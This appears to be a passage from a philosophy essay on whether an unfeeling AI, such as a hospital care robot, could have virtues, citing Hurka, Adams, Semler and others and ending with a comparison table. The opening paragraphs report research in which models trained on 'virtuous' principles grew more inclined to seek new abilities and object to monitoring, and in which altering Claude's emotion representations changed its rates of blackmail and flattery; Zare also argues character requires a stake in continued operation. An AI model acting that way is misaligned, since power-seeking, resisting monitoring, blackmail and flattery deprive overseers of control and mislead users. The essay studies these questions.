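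Their objection about character is stronger, because a machine could do the right thing a thousand times and still do the opposite when someone rewords the request. Some developers now try to train models to have a good character. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) report in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* that Anthropic wants its model Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". To test what such training does, Del Pinal and colleagues used language models to revise answers to fit a set of principles, then trained models on the revised answers. One set described a virtuous agent with dignity and projects of its own, another described a subordinate agent that accepts human authority, and a third asked mainly for helpful and harmless answers.

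The models with the virtuous principles were especially good at refusing to help with things like weapons and misinformation. With more training, they also became more inclined to seek new abilities, object to constant monitoring and stand their ground. The subordinate models were the least inclined to do these things but were easier to misuse. So a short list of principles can influence a model's behavior in many kinds of situation, as a person's character does. But a virtue such as honesty has to be stable, and these results do not show that the models' character is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites research in which the values that language models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer.

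Zare accepts that current systems lack character but thinks a machine could have it. Some models already have what researchers call functional emotions. When researchers altered the representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rates of blackmail and flattery changed, whether or not it felt anything. Zare thinks that to have character, a machine must also have something at stake in its continued operation, respond in ways shaped by its past, and have a model of itself that ties this past to lasting values. A stored log of conversations is not enough, because a system can consult it without changing.

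None of these conditions mentions experience, and the nurse's zombie twin meets them all. The condition about stakes is the most doubtful. Zare points out that a system can ignore a message that its battery is low, but cannot ignore an empty battery. That is true, but a car cannot run on an empty tank either, and Véliz would say that running down is not bad *for* a machine that feels nothing. It is also unclear why an honest or fair agent would need to have anything at stake, though a brave one must have something to lose.

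Ohlhorst suggests two other replies to skeptics. The first credits machines only with dispositions that reliably produce something good, which do not require agency. The second treats agency as a matter of degree, so a system that can weigh reasons before deciding could have something of the virtues Aristotle described. Ohlhorst thinks many existing systems cannot meet even this standard. Constantinescu (2026), in *Sunt mașinile algoritmice asemenea minților morale umane?*, still denies that machines can have the inner side of virtue.

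Philosophers also disagree about how much feeling human virtue requires. In *Virtue and its moral psychology*, Sreenivasan (2025) gives emotion a central role in the makeup of exemplary people and argues against "black box" theories, which give it only a marginal role. One reason to agree with him is that sympathy can make a nurse notice a need she would otherwise miss, though something unfelt might direct her twin's attention just as well. Surprisingly, Crisp defends black box theories. If he is right about people, a robot's lack of feeling counts less against its virtue than his paper with Constantinescu suggests. Julia Driver, who also defends such theories, holds that a virtue is a trait that reliably does good. On her view, the care robot's caution with morphine could be a virtue even if the robot felt nothing.

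### Loving the good

Other accounts locate virtue in a person's attitudes rather than in their effects. Robert Adams, in a 2006 book, defines virtue as persisting excellence in "being for the good". One can be for something by loving or enjoying it, but also by respecting it, wanting it, speaking up for it or working to protect it. Thomas Hurka, in a 2001 book, says that the virtuous person loves what is good and hates what is evil, each for its own sake. For Hurka, loving something means having a favorable attitude toward it in one's desires, actions or feelings.

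Hurka adds that loving a good thing is itself good. If it is good that a patient recovers, it is also good that his nurse wants him to recover, even if her wanting it doesn't help him. The attitude always has less value than its object, so nobody should wish for more illness in order to have more compassion. On this view, good character can make the world better even apart from its effects.

To find out whether an unfeeling being could do this too, we need a case in which its character has no effects. Suppose the nurse is stuck in an elevator during the evening round. She worries about a patient who needs his medicine and tries everything she can think of to get out. Another nurse gives him the medicine, and the patient never learns what happened. It still seems good that she cared. Now suppose the care robot is stuck in the elevator instead. It ranks the patient's medicine above its other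 tasks and keeps looking for a way out. Many people would find this impressive engineering but would hesitate to say that it makes the world better in itself.

This hesitation might show that love has to be felt, but it might also come from a doubt that the robot wants anything. If its goal is a real desire, as it would be on the most widely held theory of desire, then the robot loves the patient's good in two of Hurka's three ways, by desiring it and by acting for it. On Hurka's account, its character would then have some value, though less than the nurse's. Adams's list also includes several attitudes, such as respect, that an unfeeling agent might have. A critic could answer that wanting something and working for it count as love only in a being that can also feel, but people do not usually set this condition on respect. A clerk can respect a stranger's rights by letting them guide him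 to handle her claim fairly, even if he feels nothing about them.

An unfeeling agent might therefore have some virtues but not others. A robot that reports its own mistake, knowing that the hospital will replace it as a result, is a good candidate for honesty. If it also refuses to move a manager's friend up the waiting list, it is a good candidate for fairness. Kindness is more doubtful, because people usually expect a kind person to be touched by others' troubles. Courage and temperance are the most doubtful, since they consist largely in having the right fears and appetites. Aristotle thought that a person cannot have any virtue in its full form without having all of them. On that view, a robot that cannot have courage or temperance cannot fully have honesty or fairness either.

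### Preferring someone who can feel

A hospital might have a reason to prefer the nurse even to a fair and honest robot. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) argues against what she calls Indifference, the view that we never have a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to an unconscious one when a moral decision has to be made. Indifference is tempting because we would not mind which of two equally competent human doctors made a decision, and rejecting the robot only because it is not human seems prejudiced in favor of our own species.

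Semler replies that some decisions call for more than moral agency. She points out that humans are moral patients and feel emotions, whereas an unfeeling agent has at most something that functions like emotions. She thinks these differences matter in relationships and for some forms of responsibility. She does not claim that humans make better moral decisions. Her reasons would also favor a conscious visitor from another planet, so preferring humans for these decisions is not a prejudice in favor of our species.

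In the podcast interview *108. Moral Agents with Jen Semler*, Byford and Semler (2026) discuss software that advises judges on bail. Semler says that even if such software were unbiased, people may care about more than the probability that a defendant will reoffend. They may also want the decision-maker to recognize the defendant as a person.

The reason seems strongest in close relationships. If a man discovered that his oldest friend had never felt anything for him, he would have lost something important, even if the friend had never let him down. But a judge is not the defendant's friend, and many people want judges to set their feelings aside. A better reason to want a conscious judge is that she could be locked up herself, and knows something of what she is imposing. Checking a dose of morphine involves hardly any relationship, so a patient has little reason to mind if an unfeeling agent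 does it well, though he might still want the nurse rather than the robot to sit with him when he is dying.

### Five positions on a well-behaved machine

The table compares what five positions imply about an AI system that behaves well and has no experience of any kind. "Inferred" marks an answer that the author does not give but that seems to follow from the author's other claims.

| Author | Is it a moral agent? | Could it be virtuous? | Could its character make the world better, apart from its effects? |
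|---|---|---|---|
| Véliz | No, because it cannot value anything | No (inferred) | No, because it has no attitude toward the good (inferred) |
| Himma | No, because it is not conscious | No, if only moral agents have virtues (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| Johnson | No, because it has no intending to act | No, if only moral agents have virtues (inferred) | No, because its good tendencies come from its designers and users (inferred) |
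| Semler | It could be, if it can act for moral reasons and be responsible, but good behavior is not enough | Perhaps, though not in Aristotle's full sense (inferred) | Perhaps, if unfelt desires count as love of the good (inferred) |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes, in the minimal sense, if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable | It can be "morally good" by staying within a threshold, but this is not virtue in Aristotle's sense (inferred) | Probably not, because they judge an agent by its actions (inferred) |
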